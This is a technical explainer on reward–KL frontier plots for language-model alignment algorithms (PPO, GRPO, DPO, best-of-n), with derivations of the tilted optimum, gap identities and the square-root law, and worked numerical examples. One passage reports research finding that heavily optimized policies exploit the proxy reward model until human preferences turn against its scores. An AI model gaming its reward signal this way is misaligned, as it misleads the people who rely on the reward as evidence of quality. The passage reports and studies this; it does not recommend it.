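# Reward–KL frontiers: measuring how efficiently alignment algorithms trade reward against divergence from the reference model

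## What the plot shows and the objective behind it

A reward–KL frontier is a curve that shows how much reward a language model has gained from an alignment algorithm against how far the algorithm has moved it from the original model. Alignment here means training a model to give the responses that people prefer. Most alignment methods have to balance raising the reward, a score for the quality of the responses, against keeping the model close to the original. Researchers usually measure how far the model has moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard quantity from information theory. The plot has KL on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis.

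### The objective

A language model responds to a prompt x one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random with probabilities that depend on the prompt and the tokens so far. The product of the probabilities of the tokens in a response y is π(y|x), the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, and training changes that distribution. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before alignment training, usually already trained on good example responses. The policy, π, starts as a copy of the reference model and changes during alignment training.

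The reward r(x,y) is a number that scores a response. In most of this work it comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model so that the difference between two summaries' scores predicts the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other. A difference of 1 predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring summary about 73% of the time. Because only differences matter, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions.

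Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where the mean runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL coefficient β is a price: how much reward one unit of KL has to bring in to be worth spending. The policy that maximizes this expression has a known formula, the tilted optimum.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty even when the reward was known exactly. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward for continuing passages from books. Because the classifier measures only how positive a text is, they expected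 unconstrained optimization against it to produce incoherent text. In their style tasks, the KL term was part of the task definition, as a proxy for coherence and staying on topic.

### KL divergence in nats

For a single response y to a prompt x, the log ratio is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is positive if the policy makes the response more likely than the reference model does, and negative if the policy makes it less likely. The KL divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the mean log ratio over responses drawn from the policy. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

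Take a prompt with only two possible responses, one polite and one curt, and a reference model that gives each with probability 0.5. Training moves the policy to 0.9 polite and 0.1 curt. The log ratio is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for the polite response and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for the curt one, so

KL = 0.9 × 0.588 + 0.1 × (−1.609) = 0.368 nats.

If the polite response earns a reward of 1 and the curt one 0, the policy has raised its mean reward from 0.5 to 0.9 with a KL divergence of 0.368 nats. The KL grows faster than the reward gain. Raising the polite response's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 produces a KL of 0.020 nats, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 produces 0.082, which is about four times the KL for twice the gain.

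The order of the two distributions matters. Averaging over the reference model's responses instead, KL(π_ref‖π), gives 0.511 nats for the same pair. If the policy never gives the curt response, KL(π‖π_ref) is log 2, or 0.693 nats, but KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite because the reference model still gives that response. The direction used in the training objective therefore puts a fairly small penalty on dropping responses, but a large one on favouring responses that the reference model almost never gives.

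The probability of a response is a product over tokens, so its log ratio is a sum over tokens, and the KL of the whole response adds up a contribution from each position. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, treat the simplest case, where a model draws every token independently from the same distribution and the optimal policy's KL over m tokens is exactly m times its KL per token. Real models are more complicated, but length still matters. Ziegler and colleagues trained a small model to write 24-token continuations at a target of 8 nats, or a third of a nat per token. A 200-token answer at only 0.1 nats per token is 20 nats from the reference model. Two plots with "KL" on the axis can therefore differ by a factor of the response length if one of them shows a per-token mean. Here, "KL" without qualification means the KL of the whole response.

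### Four algorithms

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm, was the main algorithm used in the early papers. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts β times the log ratio from each score. PPO then makes responses more likely if they did better than expected, with a clipping rule that discourages large changes in one update. A value model, an extra network typically as large as the policy, estimates the expected score.

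Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, so training makes a response more likely if it scored above that average. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) version, the KL penalty is a separate term in the training objective rather than part of each response's reward.

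Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a different route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve the formula for the tilted optimum backwards: the reward equals β times the log ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt compete, so DPO can train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with the loss

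−log σ(β × [log ratio of the preferred response − log ratio of the rejected one]),

where σ is the logistic function. There is no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cautions that people often take DPO to involve no reward model at all, when the policy's own log ratio is serving as one.

Best-of-n does not train the policy. It draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward, so the extra computation happens at the time of use. This method can be hard to beat. The best question-answering system in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a model that had learned to browse the web from human demonstrations. Best-of-n still defines a distribution over responses, so it has a KL divergence from the reference model and can be plotted.

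PPO, GRPO and best-of-n need an explicit reward, from a reward model or another scoring rule. DPO can train on preference pairs alone, but placing a DPO policy on a reward–KL plot still requires scoring its responses.

### Why a reward score cannot rank algorithms

Suppose that a PPO policy reaches a mean reward of 3.0 and a DPO policy 2.5. PPO may be the better algorithm, or it may just have moved further from the reference model because somebody chose a lower β or trained for longer. Stiennon and colleagues found that average reward rises as β falls in PPO, and as n grows in best-of-n, so changing one setting can raise either method's score. Holding β fixed does not ensure a fair comparison. Ziegler and colleagues report that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they adjusted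 β during training to steer each run to a chosen KL.

Equal reward scores can also mislead, because they don't show how far each policy has moved from the reference model. In the earlier example of polite and curt responses, suppose the polite response has two wordings, each with probability 0.25 under the reference model and a reward of 1. A policy that gives each polite wording probability 0.45 earns a mean reward of 0.9. So does a policy that gives the first wording probability 0.9 and never uses the second. The first policy is 0.368 nats from the reference model and the second is 0.992, so the second diverges by an extra 0.624 nats without earning more reward.

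The extra distance matters to the extent that it carries risk. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies at a range of KL coefficients and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but under heavy optimization people's preferences departed from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. This is the gap between the proxy reward, which training optimizes, and the gold reward, which is treated as the truth. A high score far from the reference model is therefore weaker evidence of quality than the same score close to it.

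### Reading the plot

The reference model is at the left edge, at zero KL and its own mean reward. Many papers shift the scores so that this reward is zero. Every other point is one policy, either a single checkpoint of a training run or best-of-n at a single n. Higher reward and lower KL are better, so the best policies are toward the top left.

A curve joins the points that one algorithm can reach, and its shape can depend on how the researchers collected them. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), each point is a model after convergence, for β between 0.025 and 1, with reward and KL averaged over 10 generations. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the points come from evaluations every 100 training steps. A sweep over β compares finished models, while a series of checkpoints also reflects how reward and KL changed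 during each run, so the two methods may produce different curves. The best points that an algorithm's runs reached form its empirical frontier. The optimal curve is the highest reward that any policy can reach at each KL, and it lies above every empirical frontier if both axes are free of measurement error.

Some papers put √KL on the horizontal axis, or scale the axis that way, because of the fourfold increase in KL in the example above. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) points out that for small changes to a policy, reward moves in proportion to the change and KL in proportion to its square, so reward should grow roughly as √KL. The paper's training curves were close to straight lines on that scale for much of training. On an ordinary KL axis the same curves flatten, which a reader could mistake for the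 algorithm becoming less effective.

One policy dominates another if it earns at least as much reward at no greater KL and is strictly better on one of the two. The policy with two polite wordings dominates the one with a single wording. One curve dominates another if it is higher at every KL that both curves reach, so its algorithm earns more reward at any KL in that range.

Curves that cross are harder to compare. Suppose algorithm A earns a reward of 2.0 at 5 nats and 2.5 at 20 nats, while algorithm B earns 1.5 and 3.5 (invented numbers). A is better under a tight KL limit and B under a loose one, so the choice between them depends on how much KL is acceptable. The β in the objective is one way to specify this. At β = 0.2, A's policy at 5 nats scores 2.0 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, and B's at 20 nats scores 3.5 − 0.2 × 20 = −0.5. At β = 0.05, they score 1.75 and 2.5, so B's is better. The two policies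 tie at β = 0.1, the slope of the straight line between them.

β controls the trade-off between reward and KL less cleanly in actual training runs than in theory. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient to 0.001, and KL was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically reduced reward by less than 0.1. They remark that it might have been wholly unnecessary. Training length mostly determined where their policies fell on the plot.

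### Where the plot came from

The plot dates back to at least 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues plotted reward against KL for a 124-million-parameter model on the sentiment task, showing PPO runs alongside an estimate of the optimal curve. PPO fell well short of the optimum after 2 million training continuations, and longer training closed most of the gap.

Work on summarization and then on assistants made this plot familiar. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues plotted human preference against KL. In an appendix, they compared PPO with best-of-n and found that the PPO policy was farther from the reference model at the same average reward. They also report, without showing the data, that people judged the two to be of similar quality. If that is right, the additional KL did no visible harm in their setting, which counts against reading the horizontal axis as a measure of damage. Two years later,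 Bai and colleagues plotted reward against √KL over whole training runs of an assistant.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explicitly treats KL as a resource and finds that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n. It also warns against using KL to compare how much optimization different algorithms have done, since a policy can drift in directions unrelated to the reward, as in the example with the two wordings. A reward–KL plot is still valid if KL is treated only as a quantity to keep low. The drifting policy can then fairly be called inefficient, but the plot doesn't show whether a nat of KL from PPO does the same harm as a nat from best-of-n.

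Reward–KL plots were routine by 2024. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes comparing algorithms at a fixed KL from the initial model as common practice. Yang and colleagues also describe reporting "reward-KL tradeoff curves" as common practice, and they list the DPO paper among the studies that do so.

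## The best achievable curve and what a gap below it means

Comparing algorithms at a fixed KL shows which earns more reward, but not the highest reward achievable at that KL. Two algorithms can be close together on the plot and both far below the optimum. The training objective has an exact solution, which gives the optimal curve and a precise meaning to the distance between that curve and any policy below it.

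The simplest case is a single prompt, where r(y) is the reward of response y and π(y) is its probability. The number of possible responses is finite because the model's vocabulary is finite and response length is limited.

### The tilted optimum

For a given β, the task is to find the policy that maximizes E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref). *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing a model's responses while it generates them, includes a short derivation. The probabilities have to sum to 1, which calls for a Lagrange multiplier μ. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

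r(y) − β·(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + μ = 0.

Since β and μ are the same for every response, the log ratio must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the tilted optimum:

π*_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

The objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so there is no other maximum.

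The formula reweights the reference model's responses. Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability, relative to the others, by e^(1/β). Two responses with the same reward keep their original probability ratio, and a response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability. The tilted optimum is also called the posterior because the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood.

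Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, build a training method on one property of this solution. At the optimum, the reward minus β times the log ratio has the same value, β·log Z, for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective. Rearranged, the property becomes

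r(y) = β·log[π*_β(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·log Z,

which is also the equation behind DPO. Averaging both sides over the responses of any policy π, and then subtracting β·KL(π‖π_ref), gives

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*_β).

The left side is the training objective. On the right, β·log Z doesn't depend on π, so a policy's objective falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the tilted optimum. Tang and colleagues prove this for an average over prompts. Raising the objective is therefore equivalent to reducing that divergence.

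### From one optimum to the whole curve

The objective penalizes KL, whereas a reader of the plot wants to know the highest reward at a given KL. The two problems have the same solutions. If some policy had a higher expected reward than π*_β with no more KL, it would score higher on the objective, which is impossible because π*_β maximizes it. So every tilted optimum lies on the optimal curve. Yang and colleagues prove the converse, that for a given limit on KL, the best policy is unique and is the tilted optimum whose β makes its KL equal to the limit.

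This problem is older than language-model alignment. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, treats it as a worst-case calculation, in which the aim is to find how large an expected loss could become if the true distribution lies within some KL of the estimated one. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, studied it for simulations, such as a model of a queue that predicts how long the hundredth customer will wait. His formulas carry over directly. Let t = 1/β and ψ(t) = log E_ref[exp(t·r)], where E_ref is the mean over the reference model's responses. Then the tilted optimum has

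expected reward = ψ′(t) and KL = t·ψ′(t) − ψ(t).

Lam proves this for small KL and fairly general distributions. With finitely many responses, the formulas hold along the whole curve.

As t increases, expected reward rises at the rate ψ″(t), which is the variance of the reward under the tilted optimum, and KL rises at the rate t·ψ″(t). The slope of the curve is therefore 1/t, or β. At β = 0.5, for example, a small increase in KL along the curve raises expected reward by half a point per nat.

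Since β falls as KL rises, the slope also falls, so the curve is concave. Mixing policies shows the same thing without calculus. If a coin flip decides which of two policies on the curve writes each response, the expected reward is halfway between theirs, and the KL is at most halfway, because KL divergence is a convex function of the policy. Mixing in other proportions does at least as well as the rest of the straight line between them, so the optimal curve can't dip below that line.

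The curve starts out vertical at its left edge, where β is infinite. At the other end, β approaches zero and the tilted optimum puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward, as Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. If those responses have total probability p under the reference model, the policy's KL at that point is −log p. The curve is flat from there on because the reward can't increase further.

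Take a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and a reference model that is correct 10% of the time. Tilting multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β) and changes nothing else, so a tilted optimum with success rate s has a KL of

s·log(s/0.1) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/0.9).

| Success rate | KL in nats | Slope β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 1.233 |
| 0.4 | 0.311 | 0.558 |
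| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.455 |
| 0.7 | 1.033 | 0.328 |
| 0.9 | 1.758 | 0.228 |
| 1.0 | 2.303 | 0 |

Raising the success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 takes 0.044 nats. Raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 takes 0.545, about twelve times as much.

### The gap identity

Now take a policy π below the curve, and let π*_β be the tilted optimum with the same KL from the reference model. The shortfall equation holds for both policies, with a last term of zero for π*_β. Subtracting one from the other cancels the two β·KL(·‖π_ref) terms and leaves

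E_{π*_β}[r] − E_π[r] = β·KL(π‖π*_β).

The left side is the reward gap, so dividing the vertical distance from a policy to the optimal curve by the curve's slope at the policy's KL from the reference model gives the policy's KL divergence from the posterior.

Yang and colleagues have a close relative of this result, Lemma 2 in their paper. They consider a policy whose KL is at most some limit and whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible at that limit, and they conclude that KL(π‖π*_β) is at most ε/β. Their proof runs through an exact equation, which in the present notation is

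KL(π‖π*_β) = [KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π*_β‖π_ref)] + (E_{π*_β}[r] − E_π[r])/β.

For a policy within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, and dropping it turns the equation into Yang and colleagues' inequality. If the policy reaches the limit, the bracket is zero and the lemma becomes the gap identity. The inequality was enough for Yang and colleagues to show that best-of-n must resemble the tilted optimum if its reward is close to the optimum's. The equality is more useful for reading a plot because it gives the distance itself instead of an upper bound.

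Because β, the slope of the curve, shrinks as KL grows, the same vertical gap means a larger divergence from the tilted optimum at higher KL. In the example, a policy 0.05 below the curve at 0.511 nats is 0.110 nats from the optimum. At 1.758 nats, where the slope is half as large, the same gap puts it 0.220 nats away. If a method's curve runs parallel to the best achievable one, its policies therefore get further from the optimal ones as KL grows.

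In the identity, β is the curve's slope at the policy's own KL, which may differ from the coefficient used in training. If a run with coefficient β ends at a different KL from π*_β, then β·KL(π‖π*_β) is the vertical distance from the policy to the curve's tangent line at π*_β. That line lies above the curve everywhere else, so this distance overstates the reward gap.

Horizontal distance has a meaning as well. Choose β′ so that π*_β′ earns the same expected reward as π. The reward terms now cancel in the shortfall equation, which leaves

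KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π*_β′‖π_ref) = KL(π‖π*_β′).

A policy's KL divergence from the reference model exceeds the minimum needed for its reward by exactly the policy's own KL divergence from the policy that achieves the same reward at that minimum.

### Where the lost reward goes in the example

Suppose training turns the reference model, which has a 10% success rate, into a policy that succeeds 40% of the time at a KL of 0.511 nats from the reference. The tilted optimum at that KL succeeds 50% of the time, so the reward gap is 0.1. Dividing this gap by β = 0.455 gives the trained policy's KL divergence from the tilted optimum, which is 0.220 nats.

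That figure splits into two parts. A policy can differ from the tilted optimum in how often it succeeds, or in which correct and incorrect answers it gives. A success rate of 0.4 instead of 0.5 accounts for

0.4·log(0.4/0.5) + 0.6·log(0.6/0.5) = 0.020 nats.

The other 0.200 nats come from changes in the choice of answers within the two groups, which earned no reward. The table gives the same number, since a success rate of 0.4 requires only 0.311 nats and this policy has a divergence of 0.511.

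Such changes can look ordinary. Suppose the policy keeps the reference model's distribution over incorrect answers but drops some kinds of correct answer that made up about 39% of the reference model's correct answers. It then diverges by about 0.5 nats within the correct answers, and because it answers correctly 40% of the time, this adds 0.200 nats overall. Always showing the working in one style could have this effect. Most of this policy's shortfall comes from lost variety, and only a small part comes from having the wrong success rate.

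A gap alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The optimal curve allows every possible distribution over responses, including ones that no network of the given size could represent, so a gap can come from the network, the optimizer, or stopping too early. The identity also takes the reward as given, so a policy with no gap matches the posterior for that reward, which is desirable only if the reward is good.

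### The Jeffreys identity and the square-root law

The shortfall equation also applies to the reference model, whose KL from itself is zero. In that case it gives the reward gain of the tilted optimum:

E_{π*_β}[r] − E_ref[r] = β·[KL(π*_β‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*_β)].

The sum in the brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which is the KL in one direction plus the KL in the other. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) states this identity as its first theorem, then rewrites it so that the curve can be estimated from base-model samples. In the example, the two divergences are 0.511 and 0.368 nats, which add up to 0.879. Multiplying by 0.455 gives 0.4, the gain from a success rate of 0.1 to one of 0.5.

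Their paper then claims that the identity "disproves the previously believed scaling" of reward with √KL. The identity is correct for any reward distribution, but it doesn't imply this conclusion. The identity's right-hand side contains β and the reverse KL, which both change along the curve, so we can't tell from the formula how the gain grows with KL without working out how they change.

For small KL this is straightforward. Both divergences are then close to Var(r)/(2β²), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward over the reference model's responses. Putting this into the Jeffreys identity gives a gain of Var(r)/β, and eliminating β gives

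gain ≈ √(2·Var(r)·KL).

The identity offered as a disproof of the square-root law therefore reduces to that law when KL is small. Lam derived this limit in 2013, along with the next term, which is KL times the third central moment of the reward divided by three times the reward's variance. A reward distribution with a long upper tail has a positive third central moment, so its curve starts out above the square root.

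If the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution, the law is exact at every KL. Tilting a normal distribution with variance σ² shifts its mean by σ²/β without changing its shape. The KL is σ²/(2β²) in both directions, so the gain is exactly √(2σ²·KL). A real model has finitely many responses and can only approximate this case. Still, the normal case shows that no general argument could rule the law out.

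Departures from the square-root law depend on how tilting changes the spread of rewards. Expected reward rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the current variance, which stays constant for normal rewards. If tilting narrows the spread from the start, as it does when most responses already score close to the maximum, the curve falls below the square root. When successes are rare, the variance grows at first. In the example, it rises from 0.09 to 0.25 as the success rate goes from 0.1 to 0.5, and the gain at 0.511 nats is 0.4, compared with the law's prediction of 0.303. With a base success rate of 0.001, the law predicts a gain of 0.063 at 2 nats, but the optimal policy gains 0.385. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore have a point when the reference model almost never gets a task right, because the square-root law is then a bad guide at any KL of practical interest.

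The square-root bound is a different claim from the square-root law. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves that no policy can gain more than √(2σ²·KL) if the reference model's rewards are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ². Mroueh and Nitsure keep the result in a later version of the paper. Sub-Gaussian rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's; formally, log E_ref[exp(t·(r − mean))] is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. Applying this condition to the shortfall equation and dropping the equation's last term shows that the gain is at most β·KL + σ²/(2β) for every β. Minimizing over β gives √(2σ²·KL).

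The parameter σ² is never smaller than the variance and is often larger, so the true curve can rise above the law without exceeding the bound. In the example, the variance is 0.09 and the smallest σ² that works is 0.182. The bound allows a gain of 0.431 at 0.511 nats, where the best possible gain is 0.4, and it meets the optimal curve exactly at a success rate of 0.9. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the earlier result as a "non-achievable upper bound", which is wrong in this case and for normal rewards. Aminian and colleagues use a cruder bound that needs only the range of the reward. For rewards between 0 and R_max, it is R_max·√(KL/2), which allows a gain of 0.505 at 0.511 nats.

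Mroueh concludes that a better algorithm can't break the bound, because σ² is a property of the reference model and the reward. Only a reference model whose rewards have heavier tails could raise it. For sub-gamma rewards, one such heavier-tailed class, the bound gains a term proportional to KL. Mroueh also gives a second bound, √(2σ_π²·KL(π_ref‖π)), where σ_π² describes the rewards of the trained policy. This bound is tighter than the first if training has narrowed the range of the policy's rewards without raising the reverse KL too much.

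None of these results directly concerns the training curves that led people to believe in the law. Those curves came from PPO runs, which need not follow the tilted optimum. A run could fall well short of the optimal curve and still gain reward in proportion to √KL, with a smaller constant. Nearly straight lines on a √KL axis, like those Bai and colleagues found for their assistant, are therefore compatible with the Jeffreys identity, but they aren't evidence that a run is close to optimal.

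### Many prompts

A real plot averages both axes over a set of prompts, so the best policy must divide its KL among them. Suppose a little more KL would raise reward by 0.6 per nat on one prompt and 0.3 per nat on another. Moving a little KL from the second to the first raises the average reward without changing the average KL. The division is therefore optimal only when the slopes are equal on every prompt. The slope on each prompt is β, so the best policy uses the same β for all of them. Mroueh states the problem this way, with a limit on the average KL and a single multiplier. The training objective also applies one coefficient to every prompt.

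Equal slopes across prompts usually require unequal amounts of KL. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the base policy succeeds at a rate of 0.1 on the hard one and 0.9 on the easy one. At β = 0.455, the tilted optimum raises these rates to 0.5 and 0.988, using 0.511 nats on the hard prompt and 0.066 on the easy one. Its average success rate is 0.744 at an average KL of 0.289 nats. A policy that used 0.289 nats on each prompt could reach at most 0.387 on the hard one. It could reach 1 on the easy one with only 0.105 nats, and the rest would add no reward, so its average success rate would be at most 0.694. The gap identity also holds for averages, so the loss of 0.050 in average success rate means that this policy is an average of 0.111 nats from the tilted optimum.

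On a prompt where every response earns the same reward, the best policy has zero KL from the reference model. This includes prompts the reference model always gets right and prompts it never gets right, since tilting can't produce a response to which the reference model gives zero probability.

Yang and colleagues set their KL limit separately for each prompt, which works for their theorems but gives each prompt a different β. They also say the usual plot shows averages over prompts. On such a plot, a curve built from equal limits for every prompt would be too low. In the two-prompt example, it would pass through a reward of 0.694 at 0.289 nats, and a good algorithm could appear to beat the theoretical maximum.

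Over many prompts, the variance in the square-root law is the average of the variances within each prompt. Pooling all the scores first would add the differences between easy and hard prompts, which a policy can't exploit because it has no control over which prompts it gets. Here the variance within each prompt is 0.09 and the pooled variance is 0.25, so using the pooled figure would inflate the predicted gain by two thirds.

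## Small problems in which the optimum can be computed exactly

On a real language model, a gap below the optimal curve is hard to interpret. It may come from the algorithm or from errors in the measured reward, the KL divergence or the curve, since nobody can sum probabilities over every possible response. Researchers therefore also study problems with few enough responses to list them all. They can then compute the tilted optimum, the optimal curve, and any policy's reward and KL divergence exactly, so any remaining gap comes from the algorithm and the conditions under which it ran. They can also change those conditions one at a time.

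### The enumeration recipe

1. List every response with its reference probability and its reward.
2. Choose a β, multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β), and add up the products to get Z. Dividing each product by Z gives the tilted optimum.
3. Compute the tilted optimum's expected reward and KL. Repeating this for many values of β traces the optimal curve.
4. Run the algorithm and read off the probability that its policy gives to every response. Sums over the list give its reward and KL without sampling error.
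5. Find, by bisection, the β at which the tilted optimum has the same KL as the policy, and subtract the policy's expected reward from the optimum's to get the reward gap.
6. Compute KL(π‖π*_β) directly. By the gap identity it must equal the reward gap divided by β, so a mismatch means a bug in the code.

### A source with three tokens

Yang and colleagues use a model that draws tokens independently from a vocabulary of three, with probabilities p = (1/5, 3/10, 1/2). The reward of a token is log q, with q = (2/3, 1/9, 2/9). Adding log 9 to every reward leaves the optimum unchanged and gives rewards of log 6, 0 and log 2, or about 1.792, 0 and 0.693.

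For one-token responses at β = 1, exp(r/β) is 6, 1 and 2. Multiplying by p gives 1.2, 0.3 and 1.0, which add up to Z = 2.5, so the tilted optimum is (0.48, 0.12, 0.40). Its expected reward is 1.137, compared with 0.705 for the reference model. That is a gain of 0.432 at a KL of 0.221 nats. Other values of β give the rest of the curve:

| β | Tilted optimum | Reward gain | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
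| infinite | (0.200, 0.300, 0.500) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.327, 0.200, 0.472) | 0.209 | 0.053 |
| 1 | (0.480, 0.120, 0.400) | 0.432 | 0.221 |
| 0.5 | (0.758, 0.032, 0.211) | 0.799 | 0.756 |
| approaching 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.087 | 1.609 |

Best-of-2 on two-token responses is an example of an algorithm that falls below this curve. A response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. Yang and colleagues list the exact probability of each of the nine responses under best-of-2. The best response repeats the first token and has a reference probability of 0.04. Best-of-2 returns it unless both draws miss it, so the response's probability rises to 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784. Summing over all nine responses gives a reward gain of 0.484 and a KL from the reference of 0.178 nats. The tilted optimum with the same KL has β = 1.56 and a gain of 0.543, so the reward gap is 0.059. The KL divergence of best-of-2 from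 the optimum is 0.038 nats.

Dependence between the two positions accounts for 0.029 nats of that 0.038-nat distance. The tilted optimum still draws its tokens independently. Under best-of-2, the first token appears in each position with probability 0.334, so independent draws would produce it twice with probability 0.112, but the actual probability is 0.078.

Yang and colleagues also compare the two methods on responses of ten tokens. They allow the tilted optimum a KL divergence of 0.11 nats per token, or 1.1 in total, and set n to e^1.1, which is about 3. They plot the average token frequencies of best-of-3 and call them "remarkably close" to the optimum's.

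That description seems too generous. The optimum's frequencies are about (0.389, 0.164, 0.447), which gives a gain of 0.302 per token. For any distribution, the best of three independent draws exceeds the mean by at most 2/√5 standard deviations on average. The standard deviation of a ten-token reward here is 1.963, so best-of-3 can gain at most 0.176 per token. Because rewards add up over tokens, average frequencies determine average reward, so best-of-3's frequencies can't be very close to the optimum's.

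The mismatch is probably weak evidence about how efficient best-of-3 is. Setting n = e^1.1 matches the optimum's KL to log n, which is only an upper bound on the KL of best-of-n. In the two-token example, log n is 0.693 and the actual KL is 0.178. Best-of-3 is therefore compared with an optimum that has a larger KL budget than best-of-3 uses, and the theory guarantees agreement only as responses become long.

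In their conclusion, Yang and colleagues report a broader check in which they drew p and q at random and computed the KL divergence from best-of-n to the tilted optimum. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, they could say only that it stayed below 0.5 nats. This is a weak guarantee, because at β = 1 a divergence of 0.5 nats would allow a reward gap of 0.5, more than the entire gain in the one-token example.

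### Limited model classes

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study models that can't represent the tilted optimum. They use bandits, in which each response is a single action with a fixed reward. They compare DPO with the two-stage method, which trains a reward model on preferences and then optimizes a policy against it. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization for both methods, so only the limits of the models can cause a shortfall.

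One of their bandits has two good actions with reward 1, a bad action with reward 0, and a uniform reference model. The policy class forces the log probability of the bad action to be the average of the log probabilities of the two good ones. If the good actions are equally likely, the bad one has the same probability. The policy can make the bad action unlikely only by favouring one good action and making the other unlikely too.

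If its reward model is exact, the two-stage method finds the best policy in the class, which at a low β puts almost all its probability on one good action. DPO instead favours the uniform policy, which minimises its loss for every β and every size of reward. People prefer each good action to the bad one equally often, so anything DPO gains on one of these comparisons by favouring one good action, it loses on the other.

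Shi and colleagues also try a reward class with a single, wrong member, which ranks the bad action between the two good ones. At β = 0.1 the two-stage method still scores 0.729 on the objective, against 2/3 for DPO. The remaining figures in this table follow from the set-up:

| Policy at β = 0.1 | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective | KL to the tilted optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted optimum, any policy allowed | 1.000 | 0.405 | 0.959 | 0 |
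| Two-stage, exact reward model | 1.000 | 1.098 | 0.890 | 0.693 |
| Two-stage, wrong reward model | 0.755 | 0.266 | 0.729 | 2.308 |
| DPO | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 | 2.928 |

A reward–KL plot would not show some of this. DPO has not moved from the reference model, so its point is on the optimal curve at zero KL, with no reward gap. The policy from the exact reward model has almost no reward gap either, because the curve is practically flat beyond 0.405 nats. Its failure appears in the KL, which is 0.693 nats (log 2) higher than the optimum's because the policy uses only one good action, while the optimum uses both equally. In small problems it therefore helps to report the distance to the tilted optimum at the training β as well as the gap below the curve.

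The ranking reverses if the restriction moves from the policy to the reward model. When the reward model must score the bad action halfway between the good ones, a constant reward fits the preferences best, so the two-stage method stays at the reference model, while DPO with an unrestricted policy reaches the tilted optimum. If the two methods have equivalent restrictions, they end at the same policy.

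Online DPO, which collects new comparisons from its own policy, sometimes improves on ordinary DPO. Shi and colleagues computed the gradients numerically for rewards of 12, 12 and 0, with β = 1 and a cap on how far the policy could favour one good action. Online DPO ended at the same uniform policy as ordinary DPO, with an objective of 8, while direct optimization of the true reward reached 9.93. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0, online DPO found a better policy than ordinary DPO.

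### Finite data

Suppose people compare the first and third tokens of the ternary source. Their rewards differ by log 3, so under the usual preference model people choose the first token 75% of the time. With unlimited comparisons, DPO's loss is lowest when β times the difference in log ratios equals log 3, as it does at the tilted optimum. If the dataset has only ten comparisons of this pair and the first token wins eight, DPO fits this value as log 4. If the first token wins all ten, which happens about 6% of the time, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the policy's probability of the third token approaches zero.

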